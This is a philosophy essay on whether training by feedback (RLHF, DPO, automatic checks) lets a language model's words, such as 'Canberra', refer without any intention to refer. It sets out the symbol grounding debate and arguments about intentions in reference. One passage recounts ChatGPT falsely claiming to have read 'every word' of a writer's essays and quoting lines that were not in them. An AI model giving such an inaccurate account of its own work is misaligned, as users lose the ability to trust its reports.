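# Whether training by feedback can give a model's words and states reference when the model does not intend to refer

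## Reference, content and training by feedback

Reference is the relation between a word or a mental state and the thing it picks out. The name "Canberra" refers to a city in Australia, and so does a traveller's thought of going there. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes this relation hold. Large language models, which generate text by predicting it piece by piece, are a new case in this debate because they produce names fluently without ever having had direct contact with the things named.

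Developers train many of these models by feedback. Suppose a rater, who judges a model's outputs, compares two responses to a question about Australia, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The rater prefers the first, and a training program then changes the model's internal numbers to make that response more probable relative to the second. The rater was thinking of the city of Canberra and meant the city by the word, but the training program received only a single bit of information, which of the two strings the rater preferred. When the adjusted model later prints "Canberra", does the word refer to the city, and does anything inside the model stand for the city?

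### Three questions

Reference falls under the broader notion of aboutness, which philosophers call intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The content of a state or sentence is what it is about and what it says, and this determines when it is correct. The vehicle is the item that carries the content. It may be a row of ink marks or, in a language model, an activation pattern, which is a list of numbers the model computes in producing its next word.

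Debates about language models often conflate three questions. The first is whether the word "Canberra" in a model's output refers to Canberra. The second is whether any of the model's internal states has content. The third is whether the model as a whole means anything by its words or understands them.

These questions can have different answers. A road sign with "Canberra" on it refers to Canberra, although the sign has no relevant internal states and understands nothing. Nerve cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges are a standard example of internal content, but nobody supposes that such a cell understands edges. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) use this example in *The Vector Grounding Problem* and set aside the question of understanding from the start. In a later post about the paper, they add that a system can have states with content without having a mind or being conscious.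 They also warn that "meaning" covers several things, including the content of a mental state, what a speaker means on an occasion, and what a word means by convention.

Understanding remains the most contested of the three matters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether models understand what they read and write. If they do not, that need not settle whether their output has meaning or whether their internal states have content. It would bear on the output if a word refers only when its producer intends it to, and *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends a view of this kind. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a model's output gets its meaning from the internal states that help to cause it, so content in those states would be a straightforward reason to credit the output with meaning as well.

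### Intrinsic and derived content

The road sign refers to Canberra because of how people put it up and read it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the aboutness of pictures, signposts and words likewise seems to come from the minds that produce them. Content is derived if an item has it only because of other people's intentions or interpretations, and intrinsic if a state has it whether or not anyone interprets it.

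Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the difference with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to form words. The tracks mean something only if a passer-by reads them. A photocopied letter is a simpler case, because somebody wrote the original and meant something by it. Language models fall between the two cases. Most of the sentences they produce are new, so no human author wrote them and meant something by them, but the sentences are far from accidental.

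A state's content can be intrinsic even if its source is other people. To use Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, most people have never come near enriched uranium and know of it only through what others have said or written. Their thoughts are still about uranium, and would be even if no one ever interpreted them.

Writers also draw the boundary in different places. The encyclopedia counts words as derived because a mind lies behind them. Coelho Mollo and Millière count the words that people utter as intrinsically meaningful, and use a separate distinction, between basic and complex representations, to capture how words depend on thoughts. The charge that a model's words have "merely derived" meaning can therefore mean either that their meaning goes back to human thoughts, which is compatible with its being intrinsic, or that it exists only for the people who read the output. Only the second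 claim would put the model's "Canberra" on a level with the ants' tracks.

### The symbol grounding problem

The worry about machines is older than language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning of their own, instead of one "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad had in mind programs that handle symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. People can interpret such a program's symbols systematically, but they can also do that with a book, whose meaning comes from its readers and writer. Harnad took this part of the argument from John Searle's Chinese room (1980), a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese gives fluent Chinese answers by following a rule book.

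Harnad gives two versions of an example in which someone has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. In the difficult version, the learner already speaks another language. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters, and looking them up never reveals what any of them means. Harnad allows that cryptologists manage something like this with ancient scripts, because they already speak a language and know a good deal about the world. In the version that Harnad thinks impossible, the learner has no first language. A program that has only symbols to work with is in the same situation.

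Harnad's proposed solution already included feedback. A neural network, a system of simple connected units whose connection strengths change with experience, receives the patterns that horses produce on a sensory surface, along with feedback that gives the right name. The network adjusts its connections until it can pick out the features that distinguish horses from things they might be confused with. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in this way, combining them can ground a new word, so someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from the description "horse" plus "stripes". The scheme does not transfer directly to the Canberra case, where the input is text and the rater's feedback is a verdict on text. In Harnad's scheme, the horse itself causes the network's input, and the feedback only attaches a name to it.

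Language models also differ from the programs Harnad criticised. They convert text into vectors (long lists of numbers) and transform these by learned algebraic operations. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so the vectors are less arbitrary than classical symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the difficulty remains, since a system can relate numbers only to other numbers, just as it can relate symbols only to other symbols. They call the new version the vector grounding problem. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) frames it as the question of how vector states, and the outputs that depend on them, can be about things and events in the world.

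Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses of "grounding" in this literature. Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world it is about, as "Canberra" connects to the city. Sensorimotor grounding connects the representation to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as a remembered view of the city. Relational grounding connects it to other linguistic representations, such as those for "Australia" and "capital". Communicative grounding is what two speakers do to make sure they are talking about the same place. Epistemic grounding connects an expression to stored information, such as an entry in a database of capitals.

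The last four kinds of grounding do not solve Harnad's problem, because each ties one representation to another. We would still need to explain what makes a remembered view of Canberra, or the database entry, about Canberra. Two speakers can coordinate on a city only if their states are already about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they license. Otherwise, according to the journal version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), referential grounding is the only kind essential to a solution. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant notion but holds that the problem remains unsolved. They disagree about whether anything in a model's training supplies it, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's most direct candidate is human feedback.

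### How a model is trained

The first stage of training, called pre-training, involves no raters. A program splits a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually follows more probable in that context.

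Pre-training produces a system that continues text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pre-trained model from 2024. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with unrelated fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. The model could therefore produce the correct name before any preference tuning. A model that had gone through the later stages gave only the name and the dates of both terms.

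Next, in instruction tuning, developers collect instructions with suitable responses and keep training the model to predict the next token, but count only its predictions of the response. In Lambert's example, a pre-trained model might follow "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany, because its training data contains many lists of questions. After instruction tuning, it answers that the capital is Paris. So far, developers have shown the model what to produce, but nobody has judged the responses it produces itself.

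Preference tuning brings in the judgement. Raters see two or more responses to the same prompt and mark which is better. The method needs a formula for such choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If a and b are two responses, and r(a) and r(b) are numerical scores for them, then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

P is the probability that a rater picks a over b. The logistic function σ turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Developers usually get the scores from a second network, the reward model. They build it by altering a language model to return a single number for a response, then adjusting it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

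This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score would leave each probability unchanged. No particular score for "The capital of Australia is Canberra" therefore corresponds to truth. The score only places the sentence above or below other responses, and it does not include the rater's reason for the choice.

With a reward model in hand, developers can carry out reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They look for the model π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

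E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a prompt and y is a response that π generates for it. The reward model gives that response the score r(x, y), and E stands for the average over prompts and responses. π₀ is the starting model, usually the one that came out of instruction tuning, and π(y|x) is the probability that π gives to y after x. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much π differs from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over responses from π, and it is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgement, and training a model too hard to raise its score can make it worse by the standards the score was meant to capture.

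The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form. Call it π₁. For every prompt and response,

π₁(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for the prompt x add up to one. The ideal outcome of RLHF is therefore a reweighting of the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives the Canberra and Sydney sentences the same probability, the reward model puts Canberra one point ahead, and β is 0.5. The odds then become e², or roughly seven to one, in favour of Canberra. A sentence to which π₀ gave no probability at all would still have none. Actual training only approximates this solution, but the formula makes clear how much the feedback relies on what earlier stages have put in place.

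Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model. Solving the last equation for the score gives r(x, y) = β log(π₁(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The term with Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the model under training in place of π₁, yields the DPO loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

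L = −E[log σ(β log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) − β log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)))].

In this formula, a is the response the rater preferred, b is the one the rater rejected, x is their shared prompt, and E is now the average over all recorded comparisons. The logarithms are natural, and π, π₀, β and σ are as before. At the start of training, π and π₀ are the same model, so both ratios equal one and the loss for the Canberra pair is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the Canberra sentence and halves that of the Sydney sentence, and β is 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63.

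The DPO loss rewards only a wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Lambert reports that in practice DPO can lower the probability of both, with the rejected one falling further. So feedback sometimes "strengthens" the preferred response only relative to the rejected one.

For some tasks developers replace the reward model with an automatic check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert's example asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the model's final answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 if it is not. A program could likewise score the question about Australia by looking for the string "Canberra". The person who was thinking of the city would then be whoever wrote the answer key, perhaps long before the model produced anything. For computer code the check is usually a set of tests that run the code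 on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so the reward also depends on what the code does when it runs.

The balance between these stages has shifted. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern in 2022, used about 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, then comparisons to train its reward model. By late 2024, an open recipe called Tülu 3 used about a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, which made automatic checks popular in early 2025, still used only about 5 per cent of its training computation after pre-training. That share has since grown, according to Lambert, and several 2026 recipes train specialist models in separate domains before merging their skills into one model. The most advanced companies publish few details of their methods.

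### One kind of learning in many systems

"Supervised reinforcement" here means any training in which a supervisor's evaluations strengthen some outputs and weaken others. The supervisor may be a rater, another model or a checking program. The term is not standard. Textbooks instead distinguish supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with correct answers, such as pictures labelled "cat" or "non-cat", from reinforcement learning, in which a system chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible over time.

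In *The New Associationism*, a draft from June, Rothschild (2026) lists these as separate paradigms but argues that they have more in common than the list suggests. In Rothschild's account, supervised learning is learning driven by evaluative feedback, and AI systems differ mainly in how much work it takes to produce that feedback. Next-token prediction needs hardly any, because the text itself contains the right answer. For image generators, a program adds random noise to pictures, and the noise is the answer to be predicted. Chess is harder, because a win or a loss comes only after many moves and does not show which moves were good. One solution is to train the system to predict how promising each position is and to correct the prediction using later positions. The reward model in RLHF fits the pattern easily, because it learns from pairs of responses that raters have labelled.

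Rothschild cautions that almost any learning problem can be given some evaluative signal in a trivial sense. The interesting finding is that so many problems have a signal that works in practice. Not all do; general-purpose networks, for example, fail to recover Newton's laws from observations of moving bodies without special help. The successes also depend on network designs that the feedback did not create. Rothschild discusses an objection from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that "supervised learning is not something that happens in nature", and concedes that this is probably right if taken literally, because animals do not receive labelled examples. But they may still construct something close to labelled examples, for instance by predicting the next moment of experience and correcting the error.

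If Rothschild is right, training by feedback does little on its own to show that a model's words refer, because much the same error correction trains a network to remove noise from a picture of a cat. Someone who argues that the model refers in the Canberra case has to point to something more specific, such as the fact that the rater's verdict depends on which city is the capital. An opponent can reply that the model lacks the rater's intention to speak of Canberra, and that no amount of correction supplies it.

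## Does referring require an intention to refer?

The objection that a model lacks the rater's intention matters only if words cannot refer without an intention. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that they cannot in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Their first premise is that an output has literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and their second is that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. They conclude that the outputs are meaningless. The first premise, which we can call the intention requirement, is a claim about language in general, so human speakers are a fair test of it.

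In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) set out the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot talk is meaningful, utterances need communicative intentions to be meaningful, and chatbots have no communicative intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that chatbot talk is meaningful. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent, hold that it has such intentions. Stone and Stojnić deny that utterances need communicative intentions to be meaningful, whether they come from people or chatbots.

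### What kind of intention

The requirement goes back to Paul Grice, who in 1957 explained what a speaker means by an utterance in terms of three connected intentions. Suppose a traveller tells a friend that Canberra is the capital of Australia. As Jacob (2015) presents Grice's account in *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, the traveller intends the friend to believe this, intends the friend to recognise that intention, and intends the recognition to help bring about the belief. Grice hoped to explain the meaning of words in the same way. A referential intention is narrower, such as the traveller's intention to pick out a certain city with the word "Canberra". Stone and Stojnić say that Stephen Neale and Stephen Schiffer, two long-standing defenders of Grice's approach, treat referential intentions as one kind of communicative intention.

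Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow the intention to refer to be implicit, as when someone mentions a bat without stopping to think about which kind of bat they mean. If the intention had to be conscious, the requirement would fail, since people seldom think about reference while they talk. But allowing implicit intentions also makes the requirement harder to test, because the evidence for them is mainly how the speaker goes on using the word.

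### Bats, glasses and boots

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguity. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The word-form "bat" can refer to a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment, and which one Sita refers to seems to depend on which she intended. The same goes for "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase", which can mean either that Frank used the briefcase to hit the boy or that the boy he hit had the briefcase.

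In a variation on the case, Sita believes the thing in the window is a flying mammal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that what Sita said is false. If so, Sita's intention outweighs both the facts and the more natural interpretation. They add that if Sita could not tell which kind of bat it was, it would be odd for her simply to assert the sentence.

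These examples support the view that an intention can determine which of two meanings a word has. They do not show that an intention gave "bat" either meaning, because the word already had both in English before Sita spoke. Another variation suggests that the intention need not be the speaker's own. Sita overhears the sentence, does not know which sort of bat the speaker meant, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the earlier speaker's intention determines what Sita has reported, and that Sita may not know the literal content of her own words. They consider such deference rare with ambiguous words, but if it happens at all, someone can use "bat" meaningfully without intending either kind.

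Pronouns raise the same issue. Most readers of "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" take Maya to be wearing her own glasses. If the story has already mentioned that Sita needs red glasses to see far, readers are more likely to think Sita is wearing them. A different context could suggest that Maya is wearing Sita's glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that only the speaker's intention can settle which of these the speaker has asserted. On their view, if a model printed the two sentences without such an intention, there would be no fact about what it had said, and the output would strictly speaking be meaningless.

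The last step does not follow. Suppose nothing settles who wore the glasses. The first sentence still has a single reading, that Sita saw Maya. The second has a handful of readings, all about red glasses. Lacking a unique meaning is a smaller defect than having no meaning.

They make a further concession in their example of "Malik is quite tall". Malik is a five-year-old boy who is 130 centimetres tall, so the sentence is true if he is being compared with other five-year-olds but false if he is being compared with people in general. The speaker's intention usually determines the comparison, they say, and a model's sentence would leave it open unless the model was relying on an earlier prompt from the user. But models usually do answer prompts. If a user asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old, the comparison is still selected by an intention, which is the user's rather than the model's.

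Stone and Stojnić give cases in which a speaker's words mean something other than what the speaker intends. A doctor wants a nurse to give a patient called Mary her medication at six o'clock. The doctor glances at a watch, points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The doctor doesn't know that the watch stopped an hour ago, at four, or that Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven, and can fairly claim to have followed the instructions. In a related example, the doctor sends the nurse a text message meant for a child at school: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." The nurse carries out a medical test at four, and Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to call the message's meaning an illusion.

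A defender of the intention requirement can answer part of this. The doctor did intend to speak of the patient in that room and of a time two hours ahead, and those intentions fit what the words came to mean. The doctor's mistakes were in beliefs about the patient's identity and the time. The text message is harder to explain this way, because the doctor had no intention about the nurse's patient. It suggests that the setting in which words are received can override the intention behind them, at least for expressions that depend on the setting as much as "the test" does.

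### From choosing a meaning to having one

Hattiangadi and Schoubye anticipate the objection that many words, unlike those in the examples so far, do not have several established meanings. They reply with a general argument. An expression is in itself only a sound, a gesture or a row of marks, which people could interpret in infinitely many ways. Linguistic conventions give it a standing meaning, which it carries from one occasion to the next. These conventions are arbitrary and change over time. "Awful" and "bully" once meant other things, and English might never have existed if the Angles and Saxons had died out before reaching Britain. A language is useful for communication only if its speakers converge on the same interpretation. But several conventions may be available on a given occasion, and the speaker's communicative intention has to determine which one applies.

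Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of Sita, who says "There is something in the boot." In Canadian English a boot is footwear, while in British English it can also be the storage space of a car. Sita's intention therefore has to settle which variety of English she is speaking. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that an intention is sufficient. Speakers cannot make words mean whatever they like, as Humpty Dumpty claimed to do in *Through the Looking-Glass*. In Toronto, among Canadians, Sita cannot use the sentence to speak of a car, because she has no reason to think her audience could recognise what she intended.

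This part of the argument concerns how words come to have meaning, and it could be taken to support either of two claims. The weaker claim is that marks would mean nothing unless some people, at some time, had used them with intentions and expectations about one another. That is plausible, and it is compatible with a model's "Canberra" referring to the city, since people established the name before anyone built the model. The stronger claim is that whoever or whatever produces a particular instance of the word must also have an intention. The infinity of possible interpretations gives little support to this claim, because the conventions of English already exclude nearly all of them. In the "boot" example two remain, and in Toronto the audience leaves Sita only one.

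The stronger claim would follow if taking part in a convention required an intention. A wave that leaves the shape of the word "boot" on a beach has not spoken Canadian or British English, even if only Canadians are nearby.

### Ersatz meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that chatbot outputs seem meaningful and that people gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from them. They explain this by saying that the outputs have ersatz meaning, which is to say that readers can interpret the strings as they would a speaker's words, although no speaker meant anything by them. They themselves cite ChatGPT for the average height of five-year-old boys.

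Their model for this is an example by Hilary Putnam (1981), in which an ant crawling across sand happens to leave a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam denied that the ant had drawn Churchill, since it had never seen him and had no intention of depicting anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare ant tracks that happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with a text message from a friend called Luke containing the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

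The ant has neither an intention to refer to Churchill nor any history connecting its line to him, so the example doesn't show which of the two matters. A model's output may also lack an intention behind it, but it does have a connecting history. The model prints "Canberra" after questions about Australia's capital because people used that name for the city in the text it was trained on.

Stone and Stojnić object that we need the ordinary meaning of chatbot text in order to criticise it. In their example, from June 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to assess her essays. It produced a claim to have read "every word" and quoted lines that were not in the essays. We can call this output false only if we take it to be about her essays. A sceptic can reply that ChatGPT produced text that readers were likely to interpret as a false description. Stone and Stojnić find such paraphrases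 cumbersome, and fear that the same treatment would make an illusion of much human speech, including the doctor's text message.

The sceptic can stay consistent by using a paraphrase, but ersatz meaning then has to divide outputs into true and false exactly as literal meaning would. A rater who marks down "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would be responding to an ersatz falsehood, and the training would run the same way. The remaining dispute is whether the words themselves are about Sydney or are about it only through the rater's reading.

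### Keeping a name's reference

Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) gives a more exact account of what joining a convention might require. On this account, someone gives a thing its name, and other speakers pick the name up from one another. Each new speaker must, in words Stone and Stojnić quote, "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference". A person who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides that it would suit a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. That person learned the name from people talking about the emperor but now uses it to refer to an aardvark. David Kaplan extended the idea from names to words in general, arguing that a speaker who repeats a word produces that same word because they intend to, however badly it comes out.

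The aardvark case shows that an intention to change a name's reference can succeed, but not that keeping the reference requires an intention to keep it. The aardvark's owner has decided on a new use for the name, whereas someone who picks up "Napoleon" and repeats it without thinking about its reference has not. Koch, whose causal theory of reference draws on Kripke's, holds that intentions to preserve reference are not essential. For Koch, it matters that the use of the name continues, which the design of a system can also ensure.

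Mandelkern and Linzen still require an intention for reference, but a very small one. On the more plausible version of this requirement, the speaker must intend a word to refer to whatever its history in the speech community has made it refer to. A more demanding version, on which the speaker must intend the word to refer to whatever fits the speaker's substantive beliefs, is false. Luke's only such belief about Peano is that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. This belief fits Gödel, yet Luke's message is about Peano.

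Even this requirement could be too strong. Few people think about speech communities when they use a name, and small children refer successfully without being able to explain what a speech community is. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore suggest that it is enough to have an implicit sense of belonging to a community and an implicit aim of conforming to its usage. Luke meets this condition, unlike the ants. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models meet it, and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

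On this view, both sides are partly right. The lightweight intention contains no information about Peano, so the connection to Peano has to come from the history of the name, and the intention connects the speaker to that history. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, denies that a word's history generally grounds its reference, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the proposal that deference to other speakers can replace intentions. But if deferring is a lightweight intention, the requirement is so weak that the bat and the red glasses no longer illustrate it, because in those cases Sita has a particular thing in mind.

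### Having someone in mind

Keith Donnellan gave the speaker's thought a much larger role in reference. In an example from 1966, someone at a party looks at a man with a glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass contains water. Donnellan held that the speaker has still referred to that man, because the speaker had him in mind and used the description to direct attention to him. He took a similar view of names, holding that whom a speaker refers to depends on whom the speaker has in mind, and that we explain this by tracing how the speaker came to think of that person.

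This would support the intention requirement better than any of Sita's sentences do. If each use of a name gets its reference from a thought, the thought does more than choose among meanings the language already provides. A producer with nothing in mind would then not refer to anything, even when the name has only one established bearer.

Kripke replied in 1977 by distinguishing what a speaker refers to from what the speaker's words refer to. The speaker at the party refers to the man with the water, while the words "the man drinking a martini" pick out whoever, if anyone, is drinking one. On this view, Donnellan's case concerns what the speaker refers to and does not settle what words refer to when no speaker has anything in mind. The dispute continues over names. According to Devitt (2025), in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, a group of "neo-Donnellanians" that includes Jessica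 Pepp rejects Kripke's view that a use of a name refers by tracing back to the name's introduction.

Pepp's earlier paper, *What Determines the Reference of Names?* (2016), separates two ideas that Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell had combined. The first is that a name refers to a thing because the speaker is thinking of that thing. The second is that thinking of a thing requires some means of identifying it. Luke's message about Peano counts against the second idea but is compatible with the first, since Luke may be thinking of Peano while knowing almost nothing about him.

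The title of Pepp (2025), *Reference without intentions in large language models*, suggests that language models can refer without intending to, which one might not expect from a philosopher sympathetic to Donnellan. In a talk on the same subject, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp applies Kaplan's distinction between subjectivist and consumerist semantics. In subjectivist semantics, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of the people who produce them. In consumerist semantics, they get it from the language in use, whatever the individual user believes or intends, much as a shopper takes a product somebody else made. Pepp thinks that human language has meaning in both ways and that the output of language models has it only in the consumerist way. Those who call the meaning an illusion assume that the subjectivist way is the only one.

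Pepp's division would explain why Sita's intention seems so important without making intention a condition on all meaning. It also preserves a real difference between Luke and a model. It still needs an account of when something counts as using a language, because a wave that leaves the letters of "Spain" on a beach has not used one.

### Millikan's reproduced signs

Ruth Millikan answers that question by appealing to the history of how people copy words. Jacob explains that she regards a convention as a pattern people reproduce because of precedent, even though another pattern would have served as well. Words survive in this way because they help speakers and hearers coordinate. People copy a word's form together with its use in a kind of context, so "clear" can belong to several families of copies with different meanings. A particular use of a word has the purpose that explains why people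 keep reproducing it, and may also have a purpose that comes from the speaker. The two can differ, just as someone can use a screwdriver for something other than driving screws.

On this account, a word's standing meaning does not come from the present speaker's intention, and the hearer does not normally have to work out what the speaker intended. Millikan compares understanding speech with perception. The same footprints are a sign of quail in one area and of pheasants in the next, and an animal can learn which area it is in without thinking about anyone's mind. Similarly, a hearer learns to recognise which family of copies a word belongs to. People can perceive rain by its sound on a roof or its different sound on snow, and Millikan holds that hearing the sentence "It's raining!" is another way of perceiving it.

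Jacob, who sides with Grice, replies that hearers often cannot identify the right context unless they consider what the speaker has in mind. Someone in Paris who says "It is raining" on the telephone may mean that it is raining in Chicago. "Everyone is asleep" is about everyone in a household that the words do not identify. "John's book" could be the book John wrote, bought, lost or gave to the speaker. In each case, Jacob argues, the hearer has to represent some of the speaker's beliefs or assumptions.

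Millikan points out that most three-year-olds talk well but fail tests of false belief. In one such test, a character called Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, and another character, Anne, moves it to a box. When asked where Sally will look for the toy, most three-year-olds point to the box. Millikan infers that children understand language before they have the concepts of belief and intention.

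Jacob disputes the inference, partly citing an experiment György Gergely and colleagues published in 2002. Fourteen-month-old infants watched an adult switch on a light box by touching it with her head. When the adult's hands were free, 69 per cent of the infants copied her. When she was using her hands to hold a blanket, only 21 per cent did, and most used their own hands instead. The difference disappeared when the adult left out signals such as eye contact. Jacob concludes that the infants took the adult to be showing them something, and so recognised an intention to communicate much earlier than Millikan allows.

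If Jacob is right, people learn and interpret language partly by attending to one another's intentions. This is a claim about hearers, and it could be true even if a word can refer without its producer intending it to. Jacob treats Millikan's history of copying and an account of the psychology of speakers and hearers as answers to different questions. The examples about rain and books also start from words that already have a meaning. The hearer in Paris, for instance, knows that the sentence is about rain and only has to find out where it is raining.

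### Could context or processing do the selecting?

When a model produces an ambiguous sentence, something other than an intention might determine its meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss "Kim won't eat the kiwi", in which the kiwi may be a fruit or a bird. The surrounding sentences will often make clear which it is. Someone with access to the model's probabilities for the next words could also check whether words for other birds become more probable, as they should if the kiwi is a bird. The vectors inside the model may also differ between the two meanings. Andy Coenen and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT, an early language model, placed the different senses of an ambiguous word in separate regions of its vector space.

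Defenders of the intention requirement can reply that in human speech the surrounding words are only evidence of what the speaker intended, so without an intention they have nothing to be evidence of. This reply is weaker against the model's internal states, because they help cause the word and influence what follows it. They could make "kiwi" refer to the bird, rather than only help a reader guess that it does.

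Stone and Stojnić argue that internal processing determines which word is produced in people too. In the psychological models they draw on, a speaker begins with a concept, which activates an entry in a mental dictionary. Activation spreads to related entries, and the most active one controls the word's grammar and sound. Sometimes this is the wrong entry, and a speaker who means to say "tennis racket" says "tennis bat". Intending to say a word is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for producing it. The speaker's word is "bat" because of the entry their mind selected and the chain of uses that leads from that entry back to the word's origin. Entries and their chains of use also distinguish the two words spelled "racket". The one for sports equipment goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the one for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation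 of the sound.

They see a counterpart in language models, which compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word and use a mechanism called attention to adjust that vector to the rest of the text. A wave on a beach has nothing like this, so the proposal distinguishes the model from the wave without mentioning intentions. Pepp's consumerist view needs an account of what it takes to use a word, and the proposal gives it that kind of account.

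Slips of the tongue refute the idea that every word requires an intention to produce that very word. But a person who says "tennis bat" still intends to speak English and to talk about some object, and makes the slip while carrying out that plan. Slips by human speakers are therefore poor evidence about whether a system with no intentions of any kind could select words.

Processing also cannot create the options it selects from. A model may distinguish two uses of "kiwi", but that alone does not explain why one of them concerns birds. Some outputs also leave almost nothing to select. "Canberra" is also the name of a British jet bomber, but no one who has just asked for the capital of Australia would think the answer meant the aircraft. To deny that the model's word refers to the city, a defender of the intention requirement has to hold that a name needs an intention behind it even when it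 has only one eligible bearer. Donnellan's view of names would support that claim, as would a strict reading of Kripke's condition, but the examples of Sita's bat and Maya's glasses do not.

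## Does a trained model have intentions of the relevant kind?

Even if a name needs an intention behind it to refer, a model's "Canberra" could refer if the model had the right intention, so a sceptic also has to show that it does not. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* requires fairly little for an implicit intention. An inner representation must be connected to behaviour, but the speaker needs no concept of communication or meaning. For example, if a belief containing Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say that a bat is stuck in the window, she implicitly intends to speak of an animal.

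By the same standard, a model would need an internal state that is about the city of Canberra and explains why the model prints the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the design and training of language models rule this out.

### Tokens, vectors and the training target

They argue that a model loses essential information as soon as a program splits text into tokens. A common method, byte pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that occur often. In English text, it will probably make tokens of "ee" and "ea" but not of "aa". Because merging depends on frequency, many tokens are neither words nor meaningful parts of words, and the token list doesn't show which ones are.

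This is true of the list, but single letters mean nothing either, and people still read words made of them. What matters is whether later processing combines the pieces. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider a program that predicts text letter by letter. They say that reliably producing real words would be evidence that the program was sensitive to words, even though its training used only letters.

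Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the text is about mammals or cricket, so the vector cannot determine what an output is about. That describes only the first step of processing. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that each token starts with a fixed vector, which attention then adjusts to the preceding text, layer by layer. The final vector for "bat" in "The cricketer picked up the bat" therefore differs from the one in "The cave was home to a bat".

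The model prints "bat" because of its state at the position just before the word. It computes the vector for "bat" only once the word is already in the text, so that vector can't have caused it. Two contexts can produce quite different states at that earlier position and still make "bat" the most likely next word.

A narrower version of the objection still holds. A person could say "A bat is stuck in the window" twice without any context, and mean the animal the first time and the sports equipment the second. A model's parameters stay fixed while it answers, so if it prints the same sentence twice after the same prompt, its internal states are the same both times. If the earlier text doesn't determine which sense of "bat" is meant, the model's states may well not determine it either.

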